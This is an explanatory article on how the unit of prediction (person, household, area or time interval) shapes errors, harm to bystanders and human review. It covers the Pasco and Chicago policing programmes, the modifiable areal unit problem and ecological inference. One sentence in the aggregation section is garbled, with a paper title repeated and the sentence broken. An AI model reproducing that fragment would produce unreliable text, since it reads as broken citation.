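# How the Unit of Prediction (Person, Household or Place) Affects Errors, Harm to Bystanders and Human Review

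## Output units, action units and review units

Automated prediction systems turn records into outputs such as a risk score, a yes-or-no label, a ranked list or a shaded map. Police forces, hospitals, welfare offices and firms use these outputs to decide whom to visit, treat, help or investigate. Someone has to choose what each output describes. A police force can score named people or streets, and a welfare office can assess a claimant or the claimant's whole household. The choice affects which mistakes the system makes, who suffers from them and how many of them a human checker can catch. It also applies to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks on their own. For an agent, the unit may be a single step or an entire job.

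The *output unit* is the kind of thing one output refers to, such as a person, a household, a building or a map cell. The *action unit* is the kind of thing the resulting action affects, which may be larger. The *review unit* is the item a human reviewer has to approve, reject or audit as a whole. Suppose a model scores people, officers visit the addresses of those with high scores, and a supervisor approves the week's list of names beforehand. Each score is about one person, each visit affects everyone at home, and the supervisor's decision covers the whole list.

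A programme in Pasco County, Florida, came close to this pattern. Under the Pasco Sheriff's Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018), analysts scored and ranked people with at least two arrests for certain offences and, after "individual vetting", put the top 100 on a list of "prolific offenders". Deputies had to check on each active person face to face at least once a quarter, and did so at people's homes. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), which gives the account of the Institute for Justice, the law firm that sued the sheriff, reports that deputies on these visits looked for overgrown grass, missing house numbers and unvaccinated pets. One told a woman that they were writing her citations because her son was on the list. Another boasted in a performance review of helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses. The sheriff settled in December 2024 and admitted, among other violations,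 that the checks had interfered with the plaintiffs' right of "intimate association", which protects family ties. That claim arose because the score was for one person but the checks affected the household.

Chicago's police also scored individuals and visited homes, but the review took a different form. A directive quoted by Martinez (2017) in *SSL Custom Notifications*, a public-records request, required officers to deliver a warning letter, generally at the person's home, and district commanders to sign each person's letter.

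A system's output unit is sometimes unclear, and how it is defined can have legal weight. ELITE is a tool that the data company Palantir supplies to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), first presumed that the tool was "high-impact" and then decided that it was not. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) justifies this decision on the grounds that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data", which officers validate before they act. 404 Media's *ELITE*, a January 2026 report drawing on internal ICE material, describes a broader tool that maps potential deportation targets and provides a dossier on each person, with a confidence score for that person's current address. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* reports that officers can also draw a boundary around a neighbourhood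 and pull up everyone the tool places inside it. The accounts are compatible if DHS is counting only the output of the language model, which extracts addresses from rap sheets and warrants. For the tool as a whole, the output is a named person at an address, and the action can cover a neighbourhood. DHS's classification therefore depends heavily on a narrow definition of the output.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

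A *score* is a number that a system attaches to each unit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) defines R(x) as the true probability of an outcome for a person with recorded characteristics x, which the model estimates. Many scores in use are cruder. Pasco's gave a person five points for a violent-crime arrest involving a firearm, three for an ordinary burglary or vehicle-theft arrest, and half the usual points for being only suspected of such offences. Appearing in five or more crime reports as a victim or witness also raised the total.

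The system turns scores into decisions by flagging every unit whose score exceeds a *threshold*, t. An organisation may set t by weighing the consequences of the two possible errors, or by how many cases its staff can handle. Pasco's list of 100 used a cut-off by rank, which produces 100 names regardless of how much violence there is that year.

A *false positive* is a flagged unit that does not have the property the system flagged it for. A *false negative* is an unflagged unit that has the property. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system that, in an outside test, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. To judge how far to trust an alert, a doctor needs the *precision*, the share of flagged units that have the property. Precision depends on the *base rate*, the share of all units that have the property,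 which those two figures do not include. If 10% of patients had sepsis, the model would correctly flag 3.3% of all patients and flag 18% in total, so its precision would be about 18%.

### An example town

A hypothetical town has 10,000 people, living in 2,500 households of four on 100 blocks of 100 people each. One hundred people have a trait the authorities are looking for, so the base rate is 1%. A classifier flags 90% of these people and 1% of everyone else.

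| | Has the trait | Lacks the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 90 out of 189, or about 48%. The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of people without the trait, but they outnumber people with it 99 to 1, so more than half the flagged people lack the trait. A flag still raises the chance that a person has the trait from 1% to 48%, and the chance falls to about 0.1% for unflagged people.

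Overall accuracy, the share of all people classified correctly, is a poor measure here. This classifier's accuracy is 98.9%, but a classifier that flagged nobody would score 99%.

If the classifier catches a share s of those with the trait and wrongly flags a share f of those without it, then at base rate b

precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

With s at 90% and f at 1%, a base rate of 10% gives a precision of 91%, and a base rate of 0.1% gives 8%. The same software can therefore perform well in one population and badly in another. Precision also depends on the threshold. Suppose the town lowers it so that the classifier finds 95 of the 100 people and wrongly flags 3% of the others. This adds five correct flags and 198 false ones, and precision drops to 24%.

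Changing the unit also changes the base rate. The share of blocks that contain someone with the trait could be anywhere from 1%, if all 100 people with it live on one block, to 100%, if each lives on a different block. The town-wide rate for people does not narrow this range.

People who work with these systems can badly misjudge such proportions. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that one district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a risk score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought that everyone with a score was a gang member. The department's data listed 64,947 of the 398,684 scored people as confirmed gang members, so an officer who treated any score as a sign of gang membership would have been using a flag with a precision of 16.3%.

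### Aggregation

*Aggregation* combines figures for smaller units into one figure for a larger unit, and the rule used to combine them can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose the four residents of one building have scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, while the four residents of another all have scores of 0.4. The second building ranks higher by average or sum, but the first ranks higher by maximum. With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum rule flags the first building and the average rule flags neither.

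In Pasco's points system, analysts counted only the most serious charge from each arrest, then added up the points across arrests. Five burglary charges from a single arrest earned three points, while five separate arrests, each for one burglary, earned fifteen in total. The Sheriff's Office gave a sensible reason for counting only one charge per arrest. Some officers file every charge that applies and others file only the most serious, so adding up charges would partly measure officers' habits. The Office also wanted to give repeated offending more weight than the number of charges. Aggregation rules contain judgements like these, which someone who sees only the total cannot work out.

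Totals for groups can also conceal who bears the errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), *Picking on the Same Person* (2022)

 compared how often several models fail the same people with how often they fail the same racial groups, using US census data. The group figures showed almost no clustering of failures. The figures for individuals showed clearly more, so an audit by group could have missed people whom every model failed.

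### Granularity, accuracy and resolution

*Granularity* is how finely a system divides the world in its outputs. A score for each person is more granular than a score for each block. *Accuracy* is how often the outputs are right. *Resolution* is how fine the input data are. The three vary separately, and people can easily mistake a detailed output for a reliable one.

Chicago's model worked at the finest level available, scoring individuals on their chance of becoming the victim or offender in a shooting within 18 months. Yet the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General judged the scores unreliable. The police had left them unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019, and some records showed criminal activity after the person's date of death. Everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor driving offence, received a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrest received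 none because the police had no unique identifier for victims. The output unit was therefore a person with an arrest record, and the model missed every future victim outside that group, however accurate it was for the people it scored.

Finer units can also make accurate prediction harder. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (2023) describes a Dutch procedure that recommends where families with residence permits should settle, based on their chances of finding work. More and smaller regions would give the procedure more options, but each region needs enough past cases to train a model, and the regions have to suit the administration. The designers chose 35 labour market regions, with a separate model for each. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) note in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* that giving aid to whole groups rather than to individuals requires less personal information but targets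 the aid less precisely.

Resolution can be finer or coarser than the output. Pasco's analysts used reports of individual crimes to mark out two priority areas per district, which together covered roughly 7 to 10 square miles. Resolution would be coarser than the output if the example town gave every resident the average score of their block. The town would then have 10,000 personal scores with at most 100 different values, and everyone on a block would have the same score.

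### What a system may do

An *action space* is the set of actions a system is able and permitted to take. For decisions about people, Liu and colleagues describe it as a set of allowable actions from which the institution picks. Before trial, for example, a judge can release a defendant without conditions, release them with conditions, set bail or order detention. A prediction that the defendant may miss a court date can feed into any of these actions, so a score's error rate is of little use in judging the harm an error does unless one also knows which actions are available.

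Staff may not know all the ways a prediction is used. Several Chicago police officials, including a bureau chief, told the Inspector General's staff that the risk models were used only for the home-visit programme, which was meant to connect people with social services. But police directives also applied the scores to an enhanced prosecution programme and a gang strategy.

A language model's default action is to produce one token, a word or piece of a word. Its action space is then its whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains; designers can shrink it by blocking tokens that would break a required format. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) defines an agent's action space as the union of two sets, A_text ∪ A_action. A_text contains language that does not directly alter anything outside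 the model, and A_action contains operations that fetch information or change an environment, such as running a search. An operation in A_action may itself be a sequence of smaller actions, so "one action" by an AI agent has no fixed size.

### Three questions about any unit

Standard evaluations tend to treat each case as self-contained. Liu and colleagues list the usual assumption of *no interference*, that a decision about one person does not affect other people's outcomes. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) finds a related assumption in many experiments on decision aids. Researchers randomise which cases come with a score and assume that a score in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. The assumption about outcomes failed in Pasco, where a decision about a son led to citations for his mother. Such failures are to be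 expected when the action unit is larger than the output unit, and an error rate per person then leaves three questions unanswered.

The example town has 99 false positives, and those 99 people might all live on one block or on 99 different ones. If officers act on blocks, the number of blocks they enter by mistake depends on where those people live and who else lives on their blocks.

Who else does the action affect? Relatives and neighbours can bear its costs even when the flag is correct.

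A supervisor in the town might make 189 separate decisions or approve one list of 189 names. The supervisor's ability to check them depends as much on the evidence attached to each name as on the number of names. For a separate list of at-risk schoolchildren, Pasco's analysts replaced the underlying counts with colour shading. They also merged abuse, neglect and other childhood experiences into a single category, because most of those details were sensitive or barred from disclosure. This kept private details off the list, but a reader who doubted a child's rating could not see which entry had produced it.

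## How redrawing areas changes the statistics

An agency could merge the example town's 100 blocks into ten wards, or keep 100 areas but draw their borders along different streets. The residents would be the same, but the rates, rankings and correlations that the agency calculated from their records could change. Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem* (MAUP). Gehlke and Biehl described part of it in 1934, and Openshaw and Taylor named it in 1979. Wong (2004) explains in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* that the units are "modifiable" because many of their boundaries are artificial and can be changed.

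The problem has two parts. The *scale effect* is the change in results from merging small areas into fewer, larger ones, or from splitting large areas up. The *zoning effect* is the change in results from moving the borders while keeping the number of areas about the same.

Wong illustrates both the scale effect and the zoning effect with Washington, D.C. The 2000 Census divided the city into 188 tracts and subdivided those into 433 block groups, so comparing the two levels shows the scale effect. Wong uses the city's 27 zip code areas, which have different boundaries, to illustrate the zoning effect, although with so few areas the comparison also involves scale. The average share of non-white residents was 71.8% across block groups, 72.4% across tracts and 56.1% across zip codes. The citywide share was 69.2%.

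Those averages give every area equal weight, regardless of population. Weighting the areas by population would bring all three figures back to 69.2%, because every partition contains the same residents. City-wide totals therefore do not change when the areas are redrawn. The MAUP affects calculations that treat each area as one case, such as rankings, thresholds and correlations between areas.

### A grid worked by hand

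Suppose a neighbourhood consists of 16 cells with 100 residents each. The table shows how many residents of each cell have the trait the authorities are looking for.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Of the 1,600 residents, 58 (3.6%) have the trait. An agency wants to divide the neighbourhood into four areas of 400 people and send its staff to the one with the highest rate. If it divides the grid into two-by-two squares of cells, the top-left square has the highest rate, at 7.5% (30 cases). The other three squares have rates of 1%, 3% and 3%. If the agency makes each row an area instead, the rates are 4.25%, 4.25%, 1% and 5%, so it sends its staff to row 4.

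The top-left square and row 4 share no cells, so the choice of borders completely changes which 400 people get a visit. Of the 58 people with the trait, staff would reach 30 by visiting the square but only 20 by visiting the row. With a threshold of 6%, the agency would flag one square and no rows.

Merging the rows into a northern and a southern half changes the rates again, to 4.25% and 3%. The north now ranks above the south, even though the row with the highest rate is in the south, and the cluster in the top-left corner has almost disappeared. Splitting the grid into western and eastern halves instead gives 5.25% and 2%.

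*Re-engineering 1991 census geography*, a paper on designing census areas by computer, warns anyone who ranks areas by a census variable in order to target them that the results are sensitive to where the borders are drawn. An audit that compares a system's error rates between districts depends on the district borders in the same way. According to *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data*, an analyst who changed only the borders could draw an almost infinite number of maps from the same data with the same colour scheme, many of them substantially different.

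### The Iowa experiment

Much of the research on the MAUP concerns correlations. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one falls in step as the other rises) through 0 to 1 (they rise in step). Gehlke and Biehl compared juvenile delinquency with monthly rents across census tracts, then merged the tracts into progressively fewer areas. Reynolds (1998), in *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, reports two series of their results. One strengthened steadily from −0.502 to −0.763. The other began at −0.563, weakened, and then strengthened to −0.621. Gehlke and Biehl also grouped the results of random coin tosses and found that those correlations also changed, so the effect can occur without any real social pattern.

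In a 1979 experiment, Openshaw and Taylor correlated the Republican share of the 1968 vote in Iowa's 99 counties with the elderly share of each county's population at the 1970 census. The correlation was 0.3466, a moderate tendency for counties with a larger elderly share to vote more Republican. They then merged the counties into larger zones and recalculated the correlation, first using ready-made sets of six zones, including the congressional districts that each party had proposed, and then using thousands of sets generated by computer.

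To build a set of six zones, the program picked six counties at random as starting points. It then repeatedly chose a zone at random and added a random unassigned county bordering it, until every county belonged to a zone. Another version ignored borders, so a group could contain counties from opposite ends of the state. Openshaw and Taylor made 10,000 runs, a tiny sample of the possibilities. There are more than 10^74 ways to divide 99 counties into six groups if the counties in a group need not touch.

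The correlations tended to cluster around the original value, but they spread out as the number of zones fell. Openshaw and Taylor also looked for the most extreme correlations the same data could produce. For many numbers of zones, they put the limits at −0.999 and 0.999. Even with 72 zones, at least 45 of which must contain only one county, they found correlations from −0.579 to 0.927.

Random maps seldom come near such limits. Reynolds made artificial data for Iowa's counties with the same starting correlation and similar geographical clustering, then generated 1,000 random sets of zones at each scale. For one pair of variables, which Reynolds selected because its results were among the most extreme, the correlations ran from 0.15 to 0.49 with 45 zones and from −0.76 to 0.90 with 10. With 10 zones, the average was 0.22 and the standard deviation was 0.26, so most maps gave much less extreme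 results. An analyst who chooses one map before seeing the results will therefore rarely get an extreme correlation, but trying many maps and keeping the most convenient could support almost any conclusion.

In the original experiment, Openshaw and Taylor saved computing time by averaging the counties' percentages without weighting them by population. The effect remains when this weakness is corrected. With percentages recalculated from counts of voters in the 1968 presidential election and of residents over 60, 1,000 random six-zone maps give correlations from −0.36 to 0.99.

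Merging areas can change the results even when an analysis includes several variables. Fotheringham and Wong (1991) used regression to estimate how each of several population characteristics was related to an area's average family income. As they merged areas, the estimated effects of the shares of elderly people and blue-collar workers became more negative, while those of the shares of homeowners and black people became less negative. Many of the differences were statistically significant.

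Published findings can change in the same way. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, reanalysed a study that had linked regional support for Brexit to competition from imports. When they replaced its regions with the larger ones that related research often uses, the link lost statistical significance in some models. They also correlated population density with the Democratic vote in 2020 within each US state, using units from towns to congressional districts. The correlations ranged from almost −1 for Idaho's congressional districts to almost 1 for those of Minnesota and Louisiana. The Idaho figure is weak evidence because the state has only two districts, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1 unless the points tie on one of the variables.

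### Why averaging usually strengthens a correlation

The variance of a quantity, which measures how widely its values spread, splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between area averages + average variance within areas,

where larger areas count for more. Replacing individual values with area averages throws away the part within areas. Merging areas does the same to differences between neighbouring areas. In Washington the standard deviation of the non-white share, which is the square root of its variance, fell from 0.344 across block groups to 0.327 across tracts.

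The covariance, which measures how far two quantities X and Y vary together, splits in the same way. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

r = cov(X, Y) / (s_X × s_Y).

Averaging reduces both standard deviations and usually brings the covariance closer to zero. The correlation becomes stronger if the product of the standard deviations shrinks by a larger proportion than the covariance does.

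Correlations are often stronger between area averages than between individual measurements because neighbours share some influences but differ in many unrelated ways. Suppose two measurements of each person both include the same feature of the area, with a variance of 1, plus independent personal variation with a variance of 4. Across individuals, the correlation is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Averaging over 16 people per area cuts the personal variance to 4/16, or 0.25, but leaves the variance of the shared feature at 1. The correlation between area averages is therefore 1/1.25, or 0.8, even though the individual measurements are unchanged.

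Averaging can also weaken a correlation. Suppose two measurements share a personal influence with a variance of 1, and each also includes its own unrelated area feature with a variance of 1. Across individuals, the correlation is 1/2. Averaging over the 16 people in each area reduces the variance of the shared influence to 1/16 but doesn't change the variance of the area features, so the correlation falls to 1/17, or about 0.06. If an analyst assigns people to groups at random, the covariance and the variances tend to shrink in proportion, so the correlation stays near its original value on average. With few groups, however, it can vary widely from one grouping to the next.

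Reynolds tested how merging areas changes statistics, using artificial data on a map of 400 regions merged into as few as 40. The outcome depended on *spatial autocorrelation*, the tendency of neighbouring regions to have similar values. When neighbours were dissimilar, merging cut a covariance of 4.80 to an average of 0.15, but the correlation stayed at 0.80 because the variances shrank too. When neighbours were very similar, a correlation of 0.80 fell to 0.75. Correlations rose, as earlier researchers had reported, when they began at 0.4 and the two variables differed in how strongly they clustered, except in some pairs with little clustering. Larger areas therefore often strengthen correlations, but an analyst with only the area averages cannot safely infer the original correlation.

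### Unstable rates in small areas

Using the smallest possible areas avoids much of this averaging but makes the rates less stable. If each of an area's n residents independently has a probability p of having some trait, the variance of the area's observed rate is

V = p(1 − p)/n.

The variance of an area's observed rate is inversely proportional to its population, so an area needs four times as many people to halve the standard deviation. If the underlying rate p is 1%, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point for 100 residents and 0.1 percentage points for 10,000.

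In the example town, this could produce a convincing but meaningless map. Suppose all 10,000 residents have the same 1% chance of having the trait. Chance alone would leave about 37 of the 100 blocks with no cases and give about eight blocks three or more, at least triple the expected rate. An agency could easily mistake those eight for trouble spots, but new residents with the same risk would probably produce a largely different set of high-rate blocks. Because of this chance variation, small areas tend to fill both the top and the bottom of rankings that mix large and small areas.

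Merging blocks makes the rates steadier but may combine places that really do differ. Statisticians often compromise by pulling each area's rate towards the overall rate:

estimate = w × (area's own rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), with w = B/(B + V).

Here B is the variance of the true rates between areas and V is the variance due to chance. If the town's true block rates had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, B and V would be about equal and w would be one half. A block with an observed rate of 4% would then get an estimate of 2.5%. For an area of 10,000 people with the same B, w would be about 0.99, and the estimate would stay close to the observed rate. This method reduces error on average, but it understates the rate in a small block whose true rate is 4%.

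Lee and colleagues give two further reasons not to assume that smaller units are more valid. When units are small, a slight error in recording someone's location is more likely to put them in the wrong unit. Small units can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. If a city adopts one policy and a researcher analyses its 100 blocks as 100 independent cases, the researcher counts a single decision 100 times and is more likely to find an effect that does not exist.

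### Choosing, comparing and avoiding borders

Wong found no general solution to the modifiable areal unit problem, though researchers have several ways to limit it. Lee and colleagues prefer to use theory to show why a particular set of areas is right for the question. For example, some researchers have argued that drug violence in Mexico depends on which parties control municipal and state governments. Municipalities are the appropriate areas for testing that claim because municipal control is set at that level. A general claim that inequality causes homicide does not identify any particular area, since researchers can measure inequality in any place with more than one household. Grid cells are especially hard to justify by theory. Researchers like them because their borders are unrelated to politics, but for the same reason there is no theoretical reason to prefer one grid to another.

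The main drawback of this approach is that the right data may not exist, or the theory may fit several possible units. Lee and colleagues examined five years of articles in two leading political science journals and identified a plausible alternative unit in 112 of the 238 articles that used area data. An agency may choose its areas for a simpler reason. A police force that assigns officers by patrol district needs to know each district's workload. That justifies using district totals for staffing, but it does not make the district's rate accurate for each street inside it.

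When more than one set of areas is plausible, Wong recommends repeating the analysis on each and reporting the range of results. This requires data that analysts can regroup, and there are far too many possible partitions to test them all. Checking just one alternative may reveal little. In simulations on a grid of 10,000 cells, Lee and colleagues compared regression results between pairs of partitions. In one set of comparisons, nearly a third of the pairs differed in whether a result was statistically significant, though some of these differences are to be expected when merging leaves fewer cases to analyse. Even in the most consistent set, results differed in more than 10% of pairs.

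A range of results is also more useful to a researcher than to an agency that has to act. In the 16-cell grid, reporting both partitions would show the agency that its top-ranked area depends on the borders, but the agency would still have to decide where to send its staff.

Analysts can also avoid fixed borders. An analyst with the locations of individual households can build a separate neighbourhood around each one from its nearest 50, 100 or 500 households. *Kriging* estimates values between measured points, giving more weight to nearby measurements, to produce a continuous surface. These methods remove the sharp change at an arbitrary border, but someone still has to choose the scale by deciding how many households or how much distance to include. Building neighbourhoods around households also requires detailed location data, which an agency may not have and which can expose private information.

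Census offices can reduce the problem by drawing areas whose residents are similar, so that averages hide less variation. In Britain, they drew the smallest census areas this way, using characteristics such as housing tenure. However, an area where almost everyone rents may still contain large differences in health or income, so borders that suit one variable may not suit another.

### Time intervals

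Dividing time into intervals causes a similar problem, called the *modifiable temporal unit problem*. Analysts choose how long an interval is and when it starts, much as they choose the size and borders of an area. Suppose a street has four burglaries, on 30 and 31 January and 1 and 2 February, and a system issues an alert after four in one interval. Counting by calendar month puts two burglaries in each month, so there is no alert, but counting by week from 29 January puts all four in one week and triggers an alert.

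Longer intervals contain more events, which makes rates steadier, but they can hide short bursts. The interval also affects the base rate for predictions about a person. Someone's risk over 18 months, the period Chicago's model used, is higher than their risk over one month. Comparing scores from models that use different intervals can therefore mislead, even if both models are accurate.

The choice of area and the choice of period can reinforce each other's effect on a rate. In the 1980s, Scottish health researchers reported an excess of childhood leukaemia near the Dounreay nuclear plant. At a public inquiry into plans for a reprocessing facility there, critics objected that the distances and periods in the analysis were arbitrary. Drawing a tight circle around known cases raises the rate because it keeps the cases while excluding many healthy children. Starting the period just before the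 first case and ending it just after the last raises the rate further by excluding time without cases. This criticism made the finding hard to evaluate, although it did not prove that the excess was due to chance. Fixing the distances and dates before looking at the cases prevents analysts from fitting them to the cluster, but a different choice could still give a different answer.

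## What group figures can say about a person

Even if an agency has chosen its areas and calculated their figures correctly, a pattern between those areas may not hold between the people who live in them. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between individuals. *Ecological inference* means estimating facts about individuals from data on groups or areas. Any system that produces outputs about people from records about places relies on it.

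### Robinson's census figures

The best-known demonstration is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, by the sociologist W. S. Robinson (1950). The 1930 US census recorded the race, birthplace and literacy of about 97 million people aged ten and over, so Robinson could measure the same relationships across individuals, across the 48 states and across nine large regions.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Regions |
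|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the area figures give a correlation with illiteracy that has the right sign but is much too large. The census found that 16.3% of Black people and 2.7% of white people were illiterate. The rate for Black people was about six times the rate for white people, but the correlation across individuals is weak because most people in both groups could read.

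For birthplace, the correlation with illiteracy across states has the opposite sign to the correlation across individuals. Immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (9.9% against 3.1%), yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Immigrants had mostly settled in the North and West, where a larger share of native-born people could read than in the South.

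An area's totals for two traits do not show how many people have both. New England had about 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents in the census age range. Those totals are consistent with any number of illiterate Black residents from zero to 76,000. The actual number was about 4,000, which Robinson knew only because the census had counted individuals.

### Why the sign can flip

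A small invented example shows how the reversal happens. Two regions have 1,000 people each.

| | Immigrants | Illiterate immigrants | Native-born | Illiterate native-born | Overall illiteracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 | 30 (10%) | 700 | 14 (2%) | 4.4% |
| South | 50 | 8 (16%) | 950 | 76 (8%) | 8.4% |

In both regions, immigrants are 8 percentage points more likely to be illiterate than non-immigrants. But the North has more immigrants and less illiteracy, so anyone who saw only the regional totals would conclude that immigrants are less likely to be illiterate.

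The covariance across individuals in this example is 0.0078, the sum of −0.0025 between areas and 0.0103 within them. Only the negative part can be seen in the regional totals. The covariance across individuals has the opposite sign to the part between areas whenever the part within areas has that opposite sign and is larger in absolute value.

Robinson expressed this relationship in terms of correlations. Rearranged, the equation is

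r = η_X η_Y r_e + √((1 − η_X²)(1 − η_Y²)) r_w.

Here r is the correlation across individuals, r_e is the correlation between area averages, weighted by population, and r_w is the correlation within areas. η_X² and η_Y² are the shares of each trait's variance that lie between areas. In the example, r_e is −1 but has a weight of only 0.03, while r_w is 0.12 and has a weight of 0.94, so the correlation across individuals is about 0.08. When people differ much more from their neighbours than areas differ from one another, we can infer little about individuals from the correlation between areas.

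Robinson showed that r and r_e can be equal only if the correlation within areas is at least as strong as the correlation in the whole population. Robinson thought this almost never happened and concluded that researchers could not use r and r_e interchangeably.

A correlation can also change sign between individuals and groups because people behave differently depending on who lives around them. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) plots the Black share of each county's population against the vote share of George Wallace, who ran for US president in 1968 on a segregationist platform. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents, as one would expect, but in North Carolina he did better in them. White voters in those North Carolina counties supported Wallace more strongly than white voters elsewhere in the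 state, while only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states told an academic survey that they had voted for him. An analyst who inferred Black voters' support for Wallace from the county figures would therefore get a sensible answer in South Carolina and an absurd one in North Carolina, and would need outside knowledge to tell which was which.

### What the totals rule out

Area totals still rule out some possibilities. In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed how to calculate the range of individual-level answers that fit them. Let x be the share of an area's residents who belong to a group and t the share of all residents who have a trait. Let b be the trait's rate inside the group and w its rate among everyone else. Then

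t = xb + (1 − x)w.

This equation has two unknowns, b and w, so it has many solutions. But w is a rate, so it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting w to 1 gives the lowest possible b, and setting it to 0 gives the highest:

(t − (1 − x))/x ≤ b ≤ t/x,

with any value below 0 replaced by 0 and any value above 1 replaced by 1.

Suppose 60% of an area's residents belong to the group and 50% of all residents have the trait. The group's rate is lowest if everyone outside the group has the trait. They make up 40% of residents, so the remaining 10% with the trait must come from the group, whose rate is then 10/60, or about 17%. The group's rate is highest if nobody outside it has the trait, which makes it 50/60, or about 83%. With the same totals, the rate among the other 40% of residents could be anything from 0% to 100%.

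The bounds are tightest where one group makes up almost the whole area. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, describes a Philadelphia voting precinct that was 88% Hispanic, with 19% turnout. Hispanic turnout there must have been between about 7% and 21%, while turnout among other residents could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Smaller areas usually narrow the bounds because they tend to be less mixed. King calculated bounds for each of the 250 precincts in the surrounding state senate district and averaged them, weighting by population. The result showed that Hispanic turnout across the district had to lie between 0.1% and 43.7%, whereas the district's overall totals alone allowed any figure from 0% to 100%. This is a strong reason to keep data in small units even when the question concerns a large area, although rates for small areas are still unstable.

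The bounds seldom help to identify who has a rare trait. If 1% of an area's residents have a trait and 60% belong to a group, the group's rate lies between 0% and 1.7%, because the group could account for none of the cases or all of them. Even an exact rate for the group would not show which of its members had the trait.

### King's method and its critics

Analysts who need a single estimate have to add assumptions. In the older approach, *Goodman's regression*, they plot the trait's rate in each area against the group's share of the population, draw the best-fitting straight line and extend it to an imaginary area where everyone belongs to the group. This assumes that the group's rate is unrelated, on average, to its share of the area's population. The method can produce estimates below 0% or above 100%. In a 1994 court case about Ohio's voting districts, an expert witness used a version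 of it to estimate what share of Black voters had supported Black Democratic candidates. Of the 23 estimates that King reproduces, 13 were above 100%, including one of 109.63%.

King's method combines regression with the Duncan–Davis bounds. Each precinct's totals limit the two rates to pairs that lie on a line. For the area with x at 60% and t at 50%, the line runs from 17% in the group and 100% outside it to 83% in the group and 0% outside it. The method then uses all the precincts to estimate a bell-shaped distribution of the two rates, cut off at 0% and 100%, with five parameters (an average and a spread for each rate, and the correlation between them). It uses this distribution to estimate where each precinct lies on its own line, giving more weight to the part of the line closest to the peak. If the peak were at 70% for the group and 20% for everyone else, the estimate for this area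 would be close to those figures, which fit its totals exactly.

The basic version assumes that the pairs of rates follow a distribution with a single peak, that they are unrelated on average to the group's share of the precinct, and that precincts are independent of one another once that share is known. King offered diagnostic checks and extensions for cases where these assumptions fail, and argued that the method was robust even without them.

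Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1998) tested this claim in *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, using data where the true answers were known. They found that King's estimates were far from the truth and the diagnostics were unreliable. Goodman's regression gave similar estimates. A much cruder method, the *neighbourhood model*, did better. It assumes that everyone in a precinct behaves alike regardless of group. For example, if a candidate gets 90 votes in a precinct of 500 voters, 100 of them Hispanic, the model attributes one fifth of the votes, or 18, to Hispanic voters.

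In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, King (1999) replied that critics of his method had misunderstood both it and their own results, and had refused to share their data and software. *Rejoinder to King* answered that the method works when its assumptions hold, but that the diagnostics cannot distinguish its successes from its failures. In a later exchange with geographers, King's *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference* described the method as more robust than Goodman's regression, by an amount that depends on the data. The bounds sometimes add a great deal of information and sometimes very little, and King recommended adding outside evidence, even if only from a small survey.

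Kuriwaki and McCartan's more recent test gives the critics some support. North Carolina's voter file records the race and party registration of 5.1 million people, so the researchers could total the records by precinct, apply each method to the totals and compare the estimates with the true figures. The file showed that 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54.3 points. King's method estimated the gap at 72 points, and its confidence interval for white voters did not include the true figure. A newer method that adjusts for precinct features such as income, education and distance from a city reduced the error by 6 points but still overstated the gap.

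Kuriwaki and McCartan also show algebraically that King's basic model needs the same central assumption as Goodman's regression, that a group's rate is unrelated to its share of the area's population. The truncated distribution prevents impossible answers and can improve estimates from limited data, but it does not remove the bias when that assumption is false. In North Carolina, the estimate for all Black voters was biased partly because heavily Black precincts had a disproportionate influence on it. An agency that applied this estimate to Black voters in mixed precincts would be assuming that they resembled Black voters in heavily Black precincts.

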